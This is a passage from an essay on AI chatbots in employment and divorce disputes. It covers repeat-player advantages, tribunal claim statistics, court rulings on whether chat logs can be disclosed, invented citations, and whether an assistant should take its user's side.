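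The American law professor Marc Galanter described this kind of imbalance in a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished one-shotters, such as divorcing spouses, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, such as insurance companies, which have many similar cases and expect more. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call the essay perhaps the most influential ever written on law and society.

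Galanter listed advantages that don't depend on having the better case. A repeat player expects disputes, so it writes its contracts and keeps its records with them in mind. Its lawyers already know the subject and the officials. It can accept some losses because its results average out over many cases, while a one-shotter may have a year's income at stake in one hearing. It can also influence the rules by lobbying for favorable laws and by settling the cases it expects to lose, so that judges rule mostly on cases it expects to win.

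A chatbot can give an employee some of the lawyers' knowledge, but not the other advantages. A trade union can provide more of them because it represents many employees and is a repeat player itself, whereas a chatbot advises each employee separately. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* notes that Galanter asked whether people with few resources could achieve reform by acting together.

*A Classic at 25* (1999) argues that researchers had not yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead. Large employers might win more often because they have more money rather than more experience. The reason matters because free advice can make up for inexperience much more easily than for a lack of savings.

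### One grievance from start to finish

Leanne, another invented example, has worked for ten months as a stockroom supervisor at a British chain of garden centres with 900 staff. When she tells her manager that she is pregnant, he cuts her shifts. She makes an internal complaint, which British employers call a grievance. Two months later, the company dismisses her for lateness.

Leanne had assumed she hadn't worked at the company long enough to complain. She learned from her chatbot that British law protects pregnant employees from their first day of work, and she used it to turn three angry pages into a letter listing each lost shift. But the company has the rosters and the clock-in times, and its own staff investigate the complaint.

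The company also wrote the grievance procedure and can change it. According to Freeths' *The rise of AI-generated workplace disputes*, many employers are considering a general rule that grievances should concern recent events. Employers are also adding reminders that employees are accountable for what their grievances contain, because AI-written grievances often include factual errors.

If Leanne writes her letter with the company's AI assistant, the company may be able to read her first draft. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, explains that Microsoft stores employees' Copilot prompts and the answers where compliance staff can search them. Tom can't search Maria's chats this way. Illingworth knows of no proven case in which an employer disciplined someone over Copilot prompts.

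The company may invite Leanne to a meeting before it investigates. Owen John, an employment lawyer interviewed in Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), recommends an early conversation to separate the employee's real concerns from anything the AI added. The meeting helps Leanne if she understands her letter, but it could embarrass her if she doesn't.

Leanne has to contact Acas, a public body that offers free conciliation, before she can take the case to a tribunal. According to Freeths, the time limit is three months from the event and will soon be six. The conciliator passes offers between the two sides but won't tell Leanne whether £6,000 is a good one. Her chatbot can add up her lost wages and help her rehearse the phone call, though the experiment with the workplace coach Trucey measured confidence and fears, not results. The company's personnel manager has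 dealt with Acas before and remembers what the last case cost.

Acas also publishes a code of practice on grievances. BCLP's *Proposed updates to the ACAS Code of Practice* explains that a tribunal can raise an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the code, or cut it by up to 25% if the employee did. If Leanne skipped the internal complaint on a chatbot's advice, she could lose up to a quarter of her award.

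About one in three employment tribunal cases involves someone without a lawyer, according to 2023 government figures in Penningtons' *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, which attributes this partly to a lack of legal aid. A chatbot can help Leanne complete the claim form and suggest questions for her manager, but it can't persuade a colleague to give evidence against his employer. In the American dismissal cases that Ashenfelter and colleagues reviewed, unions facing an employer's lawyer won much more often when they had a lawyer too. A chatbot would have to do a lawyer's whole job to help Leanne as much.

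The company can also use its records to discredit a well-written claim. Mondaq's *AI assisted claims are here* advises employers to reply briefly with evidence such as rosters, audit logs and email headers instead of arguing with AI-drafted rhetoric. The law firm Ashurst tells employers to compare AI-written submissions with the original documents. It reports that a member of Australia's workplace tribunal treated one applicant's misrepresentations as dishonesty rather than ignorance.

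In the United States, Leanne might never get a public hearing, because many employment contracts require private arbitration. The company may appear before the same arbitrator again, but she probably won't.

### Settling with someone who can wait

The company can offer a settlement at any stage. Suppose Leanne has a 50% chance of winning £30,000. She would represent herself at no cost, and the company would spend £12,000 on lawyers, which it couldn't recover. On average, a hearing would bring her £15,000 and cost the company £27,000. The table shows how the bargaining zone changes with her situation.

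| Leanne's position | Least she accepts | Most the company pays | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can wait and doesn't mind the risk | £15,000 | £27,000 | £21,000 |
| She needs money now and fears losing | £9,000 | £27,000 | £18,000 |
| A chatbot wrongly tells her she has a 90% chance | £27,000 | £27,000 | £27,000 |
| Her chance is only 10%, and both sides know it | £3,000 | £15,000 | £9,000 |

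Many dismissed employees are in the second position. Some British hearings won't take place until 2029, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (2026). The company can wait that long, but Leanne has rent to pay and a baby on the way. And if the company has forty disputes a year, one bad result hardly matters to it.

In a few kinds of cases, such as an alleged dismissal for whistleblowing, a tribunal can order interim relief, which keeps the employee paid until the hearing. New guidance in June 2026 emphasized how hard this is to get, as judges tried to reduce the backlog. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) links the change to AI. If chatbots do lengthen the wait for a hearing, they may give each employee better advice while weakening the bargaining position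 of all employees who can't afford the delay.

The company may also offer Leanne more than her claim is worth. If a ruling in her favour could encourage 200 colleagues to challenge the same shift system, paying her £40,000 might cost the company less than facing their claims. A chatbot designed to serve only Leanne's interests would tell her to accept, which would leave her colleagues without a ruling to rely on. A union would have a reason to consider their interests too.

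### How many claims involve AI

The most detailed official figures come from Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. It received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, only 36 fewer than in the whole previous financial year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). The commission expected its total workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. Dismissal claims grew especially fast, according to an email published by DEWR, the Australian employment department. In January 2026, the commission received 1,308 unfair dismissal applications, 38% more than the three-year January average. It also received 609 general protections applications alleging dismissal for an unlawful reason, such as discrimination, 78% more than in January 2025.

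The commission's consultants surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents, the parties on the other side, about AI use. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 40% of the applicants had used AI to prepare or manage their case. The real share may be higher, because the survey counts only people who admitted it. About 60% of those users relied on a free version. Tribunal members had noticed signs of AI use by one or both parties in 50 to 75% of their recent cases, though they could have been wrong about some.

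The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, has said "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the principal cause of the growth, iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports. The reasoning, according to the Australian publication Dynamic Business, is that dismissal claims used to rise and fall with redundancies but stopped doing so around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

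The timing of the increase also casts doubt on how much of it AI caused. Bartier Perry's *Rise of AI slop Fair Work claims* reports about 30,000 applications a year before 2023 and a projected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Lawyers Weekly's *The rise of unmeritorious workplace claims in the age of AI* reports that the 2024–25 total was 10% higher than the year before, which implies about 40,000 in the year to June 2024. Roughly half of the increase had happened by then, when far fewer people used chatbots for legal help, so AI probably explains the later growth better than the earlier growth.

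The survey also can't show how much of the growth in applications is due to AI. There are now about 170 applications for every 100 three years earlier. If 40% of today's applicants use AI, that is 68 people, which could account for nearly all of the increase of 70, but only if almost none of them would have applied without AI.

The growth in claims may have other causes. The Australian government has widened the commission's powers since 2022, but Hatcher has pointed out that the growth is in the traditional types of claim, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*. Paid agents, who represent applicants for a fee without being lawyers, may also have brought in some claims. About 46% of applicants had a lawyer or a paid agent between July 2022 and September 2025, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*.

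In Britain, about 70,000 individual employment tribunal claims were waiting at the end of June 2026. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reports that new claims had risen by 28% while closed cases had fallen by 6%, so the queue would have grown even without extra claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports an earlier annual increase and judges' warning that AI makes submissions longer and more complex, but longer submissions don't necessarily mean more claims. Judges have also said the evidence that AI makes claims more complex is anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

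Changes in the law may increase British claims further. In *The impact of AI on employee disputes and strategies for management*, Walker Morris expects the new Employment Rights Act to have this effect, and BCLP notes that the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal will end on 1 January 2027. Higher potential awards would make more claims worth bringing, whether or not claimants use AI.

Employers' estimates need the same caution as the survey of American divorce lawyers. In Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, 60% of personnel managers suspected AI in at least one grievance, which doesn't mean they suspected it in 60% of grievances. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that one in three British employers with a rise in disputes see AI-written complaints as a significant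 cause, but that share leaves out employers whose disputes haven't increased.

American evidence is less direct. Cohen-Sasson's estimate of AI use in federal complaints covers many kinds of lawsuits, and many workplace disputes go to an agency or an arbitrator and never reach a federal court.

### More claims or more successful claims?

The Australian and British totals count claims filed, not claims won, so a rise in them doesn't prove that access to justice has improved. Access can also improve while the success rate falls. Suppose 100 people used to file claims each year and 50 won, but with chatbots 170 file and 70 win. Employers could cite the fall in the success rate from 50% to 41% as proof that AI encourages bad claims, even though 20 more people a year would get compensation.

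The Australian study found support for both readings. As summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), it found that AI removes some of the administrative, mental and emotional barriers that used to make people give up before filing. AI gives them a list of steps and an opinion on their chances, so they feel more confident about going ahead. It also directs people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a general protections claim. That is the right advice for someone like Leanne, whose short service had hidden a valid discrimination claim, but it may lead someone whose only complaint is an unfair boss into a hopeless case.

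How people use the chatbot seems to matter. According to HRD, users in the study ranged from those who checked the answers and asked the AI to argue against them to those who accepted whatever sounded confident. The second group was more likely to file weak claims and expect too much in a settlement. But the study didn't assign people to use AI in different ways, and people with strong cases may simply be more willing to test them.

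Employment lawyers complain about the same overconfidence. Clients read on ChatGPT that they have "a killer case", Dave Jochnowitz told Axios. He compares this to people diagnosing themselves on medical websites, only much worse. His firm represents employees, so it has no obvious interest in discouraging good claims, though it does compete with free advice. Another lawyer told Axios that clients stop believing their lawyers. In the table, if Leanne believes her chatbot's estimate of a 95% chance, she'll refuse anything below £28,500 and no deal is possible, even if her lawyer correctly puts her chance at 50%.

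Long complaints also burden employers. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* cites a Financial Times report of a thousand-page complaint that came with a user guide. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that sees many "kitchen sink" complaints, points out that an employer has to consider each point even if the claim is weak. Law firms that advise employers have a reason to stress the problem, but a thousand pages would take anyone time to answer.

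A large company can bear the cost more easily. The last row of the table shows a claim with a 10% chance of winning £30,000, worth £3,000 on average. An employer that would spend £12,000 defending itself could reasonably pay up to £15,000 to settle. A chain with forty disputes a year might refuse, to avoid a reputation for paying. A café owner facing her first claim gains little from a reputation for refusing and may want the dispute to end. In Australia, as Lawyers Weekly explains, each side normally pays its own costs even if it wins, with exceptions for claims that are malicious or have no reasonable basis.

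Small employers also seem less likely to have AI help. In a survey of 510 business owners and managers, 48% of small businesses used AI, compared with 73% of large ones (Tarre, 2026, *AI fuels Australian workplace disputes, report finds*). The survey asked about AI use at work in general, not in disputes, and came from Citation Group, which sells workplace advice. However, HRD reports that employers increasingly write their responses with the same chatbots applicants use.

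The Fair Work Commission is testing a way to reduce these costs without turning people away. In suitable general protections cases, staff try to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and resolve the dispute informally. The commission says early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. It hasn't reported whether applicants with good claims settle for too little.

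### Is the help fairer than in a divorce?

There is a good case that one-sided help is fair against a company like Leanne's. The company already had the records, the lawyers, the procedure and the ability to wait. Leanne's use of a chatbot removes a small part of that advantage, whereas Maria's creates a gap between two people who had known equally little about divorce law. A company with 900 staff will also hardly notice if better advice gets Leanne another £10,000, while the $17,500 that Maria gains is about a twelfth of what Tom would otherwise have had. And many employers already expect AI-written complaints, so they are less likely than Tom to be caught unprepared.

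The comparison fails when the employer is a one-shotter too. The café owner may know no more employment law than her waiter. If he has a chatbot and she doesn't, she is in Tom's position, and she may have to pay a lawyer to answer claims that took him ten minutes to write. Some employees have more power than their employers, as when a well-paid director with a private lawyer is in a dispute with a small charity.

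A workplace complaint can also harm individuals. Leanne accuses her manager of discrimination, and he could lose his job. The company's lawyer represents the company, which may decide that blaming him is the cheapest solution. An exaggerated accusation can harm him as much as a false claim in a custody case would harm Tom. The accused person can also use a claimant's reliance on AI against her. Illingworth describes a woman without a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement, and the man she had accused used this in his argument.

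Weak claims also delay employees with strong ones, because they all wait in the same queue. Divorcing couples share courts too, but an agreement between Maria and Tom mostly affects their own family. If Leanne settles, she gives up a ruling that might have protected 200 colleagues.

Some marriages are more like employment than like Maria and Tom's marriage. A wife who has never seen the family accounts, has no income of her own and faces a husband with an experienced lawyer is in much the same position as Leanne. If a chatbot is fair for Leanne because the company started with such a large advantage, it is fair for that wife too.

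## How do courts treat a party who uses an AI assistant?

Most couples settle, but the prospect of a trial affects what Maria can safely tell her chatbot. If she files for divorce without a lawyer and Tom hires one, his lawyer can demand relevant documents from her through discovery, and may ask for her chats. They contain the lowest settlement she would accept, a list of the weaknesses in her case and several furious drafts. If Tom learned that she would take anything above $180,000, he could offer $181,000 instead of the $210,000 she was aiming for.

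### Two ways to keep a plan private

American law has two main protections against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential conversations in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. Neither covers the underlying facts. If Maria has a savings account, she has to disclose it whether she discussed it with a lawyer, a chatbot or nobody.

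A client who repeats a lawyer's advice to an outsider usually gives up the privilege, but work-product protection normally ends only if the material goes to the opponent or somewhere the opponent is likely to get it. The company behind a chatbot is an outsider but not Maria's opponent, so work-product protection is her better hope. It isn't absolute, though. In New York, for example, Tom could still get the material by showing that he has a substantial need for it and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship.

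### The Heppner ruling

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused both protections in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyer hadn't asked him to do this, but some of what he typed came from the lawyer, and he later gave the lawyer the results. When federal agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

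The judge gave three reasons why the privilege didn't apply. First, Claude isn't a lawyer, and a privilege requires a trusting relationship with a human being, such as a licensed professional who can face discipline. Second, the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner wasn't using Claude to get legal advice. The judge thought this point was closer, since the lawyer said that Heppner had written the reports to discuss them with him. But the lawyer hadn't asked for them, so the question was whether Heppner meant to get legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it replied that it couldn't do so formally and recommended seeing a lawyer. Giving the reports to his lawyer afterwards didn't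 make them privileged, and Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyer's advice by typing it into Claude.

Rakoff denied work-product protection because he thinks it exists to shelter lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyer hadn't requested the reports, and they didn't reflect the lawyer's strategy, though they later influenced it. An earlier ruling in the same district had protected a party's own preparation without requiring a lawyer's direction, and Rakoff openly disagreed with that ruling.

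This was a criminal case about documents seized under a search warrant, and Heppner had a lawyer but used Claude without the lawyer's direction. Rakoff left open what would have happened if the lawyer had told him to use it. Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant sometimes does, but only people who can afford a lawyer could use that exception.

### When the chatbot's user has no lawyer

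On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing an employer and no longer had a lawyer. Patti denied the company's demand for everything about her use of AI in the case. He held that someone without a lawyer can claim work-product protection, and that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so typing into it doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. He also ruled that the company had asked too late, which alone would have decided the matter, so his views on AI carry less weight as precedent.

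In the same order, Patti let the company withhold two reports on its internal investigations. He wanted to protect both sides' thinking, but Warner's chats got only work-product protection, while the company's reports also got attorney-client privilege.

In Colorado, magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell responded to Rakoff in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a discrimination case that Archie Morgan brought without a lawyer. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by or for a "party", and its drafters extended it beyond lawyers in 1970. Heppner had acted separately from his lawyer, but a self-represented party is both client and advocate. She thought self-represented people should get the same protection as everyone else, since courts also hold them to the same standards. She didn't accept that people give up all privacy by using a chatbot, any more than they do by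 using Gmail.

Tom's lawyer might also try to get the chats from the company that stores them instead of from Maria. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts and ChatGPT's answers. Judge Rhonda Fischer blocked the subpoena, following the Colorado ruling.

These rulings could make Maria's position worse if she hires a lawyer and keeps consulting the chatbot on her own.

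| Maria's situation | Her talks with a lawyer | Her preparation with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| She has a lawyer who tells her to use the chatbot | Privileged | Possibly protected, but Rakoff left this open |
| She has a lawyer and uses the chatbot on her own | Privileged | Unprotected if a judge follows Rakoff |
| She has no lawyer | None | Probably protected if a judge follows Patti, Dominguez Braswell or Fischer |

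Even the middle row is unsettled. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a case in which a Texas judge privately read a company's ChatGPT conversations and agreed with Patti rather than Rakoff. He protected most but not all of the conversations, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings on the subject in about four months, all from trial-level judges, so none binds other courts. No appeals court appears to have settled the question since.

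### What a spouse with a lawyer can keep to himself

None of these cases was a divorce, and no family court appears to have published a ruling on the question. Law firms have warned their clients anyway. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* says the principles in *Heppner* apply broadly, and Ward and Smith's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* treats the answer as clear. It is much less clear for someone without a lawyer, and both firms have a financial interest in people hiring lawyers instead of using chatbots. But their caution is sensible, because Cheryl New obtained the other parent's prompts through discovery in her custody case.

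Maria's chats are also harder to protect than an employee's notes for a lawsuit. In New York, a person claiming this protection must show that the material was created solely for litigation. Maria uses one long conversation to ask how courts divide pensions, complain about Tom and work out how to tell their daughter about the move. A judge could decide that most of it had nothing to do with a lawsuit, particularly the parts she wrote before either of them thought of filing one.

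Tom can tell his lawyer that he would accept 45%, that he is frightened of a hearing, or that he once hid a credit card bill. The lawyer can use this to advise him, and Maria will probably never read it. If she worries that Tom will read her chats, she may leave out the facts that hurt her case, and the advice she gets will be worse. She may also avoid listing the weaknesses in her case, the exercise that helped the students in Babcock and colleagues' experiment, because a written list would be very useful to Tom's lawyer.

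There is a good argument for letting Tom see some of Maria's prompts. Privileges keep relevant evidence from judges, so courts read them narrowly. Without the prompts in New's case, the judge might have believed a parent's false show of cooperation. A lawyer's confidentiality also comes with professional duties that a chatbot's maker doesn't have. But this argument is stronger for prompts that reveal a lie than for those that reveal Maria's reservation point, the least she would accept. A judge doesn't need that information to divide the house fairly, and Tom could use it only to pay her less.

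### The other side's documents

A judge who protects Maria's questions may still restrict what she can attach to them. Courts often issue protective orders, which limit what each side can do with confidential records it receives from the other. In the Colorado case, Morgan had to reveal which AI tool he had used with his opponent's confidential information. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting such material into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For that material, they could use only a service whose provider had agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it, and to delete it on request.

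Morgan had complained that restrictions like this would create a technological gap because his opponent's law firm had its own AI systems. According to Baker Donelson, the judge acknowledged that her terms excluded most free and cheap tools and might disadvantage people without lawyers. In another case, a court barred the parties from putting even non-confidential documents from the other side into open AI tools, partly because nobody can reliably retrieve them once a company has trained a model on them.

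A party can also easily break such an order by accident. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling from December 2, 2026, against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Tillman had given OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the required safeguards. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his drive. The judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. If Tom's bank statements came with a similar order, Maria could violate it just by letting an assistant search her documents folder.

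### Invented citations

Courts' most common complaint about AI is that people cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin's database of rulings that mention invented citations or similar faults includes 148 from family cases, over 100 of them from 2026. The count includes only faults that a judge noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many family filings contain AI-written text, so the count doesn't give an error rate. Some of the increase may come from judges checking more carefully.

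A false citation harms both spouses. Tom pays his lawyer to look for a case that doesn't exist, and Maria loses the judge's trust when the lawyer can't find it. The judge may then be more skeptical of her other arguments, including the good ones. A lawyer with a professional database can catch the mistake in minutes, but Maria may have to search free websites. She also has to notice when the chatbot has misdescribed a real case.

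### A father who won

Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a more successful user, Amr Abouelmagd, who relied on friends, court clerks and ChatGPT in an international custody dispute that reached the US Supreme Court. He brought the case under the Hague Convention on child abduction, a treaty that generally requires the return of a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken abroad, so that courts in the child's home country can decide custody.

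Abouelmagd's main victory came in a federal trial court in Brooklyn, where Judge Orelia Merchant granted his petition on October 31, 2025. She recounts this in *Abouelmagd v. Semeniuk* (2025), her ruling on later requests by his ex-wife, Tetiana Semeniuk, to reconsider the decision and put it on hold. Semeniuk then asked the Supreme Court for a stay, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied on December 3, according to the docket for *Semeniuk v. Abouelmagd* (2025).

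Sotomayor's denial was routine. It left the lower court's order in force and didn't endorse anyone's legal research, so Bloomberg Law overstates its significance by calling it an indirect validation of ChatGPT. Abouelmagd may have had the stronger case from the start, and his opponent, Semeniuk, had no lawyer. Still, Abouelmagd got through a difficult federal procedure and kept his victory without paying a lawyer.

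### Do people without lawyers now win more often?

One success can't show whether chatbots improve people's chances. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Self-represented parties appeared in about 11% of cases for nearly two decades, and in 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The annual number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 before chatbots to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, mainly in simpler kinds of case.

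Shah and Levy compared results only for cases that were at least 180 days old and had ended within 180 days of filing. Otherwise the newest figures would include only the quickest cases.

| How the self-represented party's case ended | Before chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clear win | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Settlement | About 20% | About 23% |
| Dismissal by a judge | About 60% | 63% |

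These people's chances of winning hardly changed, and Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that victories remain "very, very, very rare". But because many more people filed, the number who settled early rose from roughly 390 to over 900 per quarter. The records don't show what people received, so some of those settlements may have been worth very little.

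Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints contained 37% more legal citations per thousand words, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases with a clear judgment, about three of 47 flagged plaintiffs won, as did 28 of 333 others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI may have written worse complaints, or it may have helped people file weaker claims that they would otherwise have abandoned.

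A model in Zhang, Esposito and Yang's *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) helps explain how people can benefit from AI even if they win less often. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of winning with a $15,000 lawyer and a 30% chance representing themselves, which takes work they value at $3,000. A $5,000 claim isn't worth filing either way, because on average it would bring in $3,000 with the lawyer and $1,500 without. If a chatbot cuts the work to $600, the person can file without a lawyer and come out $900 ahead on average.

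Before the chatbot, the same person with a $44,000 claim would have hired the lawyer and gained $11,400 on average. With the chatbot, they do better without the lawyer, gaining $12,600, even though they are half as likely to win. Their opponent benefits even more, because the average payment falls from $26,400 to $13,200. So when cheap AI help for one side replaces a good lawyer, it can leave the other side better off.

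It is less clear whether chatbots caused the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that rising household debt also pushes people into court without lawyers. It also argues that software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable. Shah and Levy's results partly answer that objection, because their detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those from early 2026.

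Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, compared the trend in self-representation with petitions from prisoners in the same court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison, or 5.7 points after they accounted for earlier trends. A cause that affects prisoners and everyone else equally, such as a change in a court's general practice, is therefore less likely. Household debt remains a possible cause because it affects people outside prison more.

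These figures all come from federal courts. Family courts have simpler forms and many more people without lawyers, so a chatbot could help more there.

### Rules for filings and hearings

Courts generally allow parties to use AI and hold them responsible for what they file. Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* reports that New York's statewide rule on AI took effect on June 1, 2026. Three days later, Fischer protected a self-represented defendant's AI chats. But his use of AI was hindering the case, so Fischer also warned him that he could face sanctions if he broke the rule.

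Most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, according to Shah and Levy, and Florida introduced its own certification duty in June 2026. In England and Wales, the High Court warned lawyers in 2025 that they could be referred to their regulator or face contempt proceedings for citing invented cases. In Australia, Legal Aid NSW's guidance for family cases lists information that people should keep out of a chatbot, including the other side's financial records.

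If Maria had to certify any use of AI in her court papers, Tom could learn that she used it to write them, but not that she has been using it to plan her offers, because she doesn't file those with a court.

Judges are stricter about help during live proceedings. One federal judge has banned lawyers from using chatbots to get immediate answers in court. In a case against Delta Air Lines that Baker Donelson describes, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while the other side questioned her under oath. When they asked whether she was entering their questions into it, she claimed attorney-client privilege. The court reminded her that she had no attorney and forbade her from using ChatGPT while being questioned.

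A witness is supposed to answer from memory, and even a lawyer isn't allowed to supply the answers. This rule is harder to apply to Maria, who would be both witness and advocate at her own hearing. If Tom's lawyer asks what she earns, she should answer without help. But if the judge asks why the law entitles her to part of Tom's savings, she is doing a lawyer's job, and a lawyer could look at notes. She can prepare those notes with the chatbot the night before, check every case in them and bring them on paper.

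## Should an assistant take its user's side?

At a custody hearing, a lawyer can argue for one parent as hard as the rules allow, because the other parent can respond and a judge decides. When a parent asks a chatbot for advice at home, nobody speaks for the other parent. Suppose that after a bad weekend, Maria asks a chatbot to help her win sole custody of her daughter. The girl's father, Tom, has twice forgotten to collect her from school, but he has never hurt her, and she looks forward to seeing him. A partisan assistant would build Maria's case, while a neutral one would explain custody law to her exactly as it would to Tom.

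### The case for loyalty

Maria has a right to ask for sole custody and to refuse Tom's offers, and an assistant that helps her do so claims no right of its own. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make this argument for AI agents that act online for a user in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They hope such agents will give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. But they are considering users' dealings with online platforms. A customer's refund barely affects Amazon, whereas a larger share of the house for Maria leaves Tom with less.

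OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for following users' wishes. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In a divorce, for example, the company would be deciding how much a wife may ask for.

An assistant's loyalty also makes users more candid. Suppose Maria has a savings account that Tom doesn't know about. If she suspects that the assistant is weighing his interests against hers, she won't mention the account, and the assistant can't warn her that she has to disclose it.

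Some people need an ally more than they need an explanation. If Leanne's chatbot gave her a balanced summary of the arguments, her employer would still have lawyers arguing only for the company. A wife whose husband has told her for years that she is bad with money may need to hear that his offer is poor and that she can refuse it.

The law professor Charles Fried gave the best-known moral defence of this kind of loyalty in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He asked how a good person can devote days to one client when others need help more, and even help that client defeat someone who deserves to win. Fried started from the idea that people may give their friends and family more than an equal share of their attention, without having to show that this does the most good overall. He described a lawyer as a friend for a limited purpose, who takes on the client's interests in dealings with the law.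 The client needs such a friend because the law is too complicated for most people to use alone.

Fried set a limit on this loyalty. A lawyer may rely on an unjust rule, such as a time limit that lets a client avoid paying a genuine debt, because the legal system is responsible for that injustice. But a lawyer who lies to the other side or humiliates a witness does the wrong personally, and loyalty doesn't excuse it.

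William Simon, another law professor, objected in 1978 that someone who serves whoever pays isn't a friend. That matters less for a free chatbot, but the comparison has another weakness. Fried argues partly from a person's freedom to choose whom to care about, and a chatbot doesn't choose. If it is Maria's friend, it is also the friend of every other spouse who opens the app, possibly including Tom. Maria's need for help still counts, especially if she can't afford a lawyer. But a real friend might also know Tom, and ask Maria whether she really wants their daughter to see less of him.

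### When a role excuses harm

Critics of full partisanship mostly agree that people need help, but ask what the helper may do to others. In *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983), the philosopher David Luban considered lawyers who do things that would ordinarily be wrong, such as making an honest witness look like a liar. These lawyers say their role requires it, and that a system with a partisan on each side and a judge between them produces justice overall. Luban found the usual defences of that system weak, including the claims that it finds the truth or protects people's rights. He thought it worth keeping mainly because no alternative is clearly better and replacing it would be disruptive, which he considered too modest a reason to excuse serious harm. He made an exception for criminal defence, where the client faces the power of the state.

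*Lawyers and Justice* (1988) argues that the lawyer's excuse holds only if the act serves a duty, the duty belongs to the role, the role is necessary to the institution, and the institution does enough good to justify the rest.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that a profession can't excuse a harmful act by giving it a respectable name. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false has deceived the jury, even if the profession calls it "zealous advocacy". Rules can make some ordinarily wrong acts acceptable, as when a boxer hits an opponent, but only if the person who gets hit has a good reason to accept the rules.

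The table compares the conditions behind the lawyer's excuse with Maria and Tom's situation.

| Condition | A trial with two lawyers | Maria and Tom's kitchen table |
|---|---|---|
| An able opponent | Tom's lawyer tests Maria's claims | Tom has no help and doesn't know that Maria does |
| A neutral decision | A judge hears both sides | Nobody hears both sides, though a judge may later spend a few minutes on the agreement |
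| Duties on the helper | A lawyer may not lie about material facts and can lose the licence to practise | The assistant follows rules that its developer wrote and can change |
| Access to evidence | Each side can demand documents | Each spouse knows what the other volunteers |

The kitchen-table negotiation largely fails this test, though Tom has some protection. He can reject any offer and let a judge decide. He could also use his own chatbot, but he has to know that he needs one.

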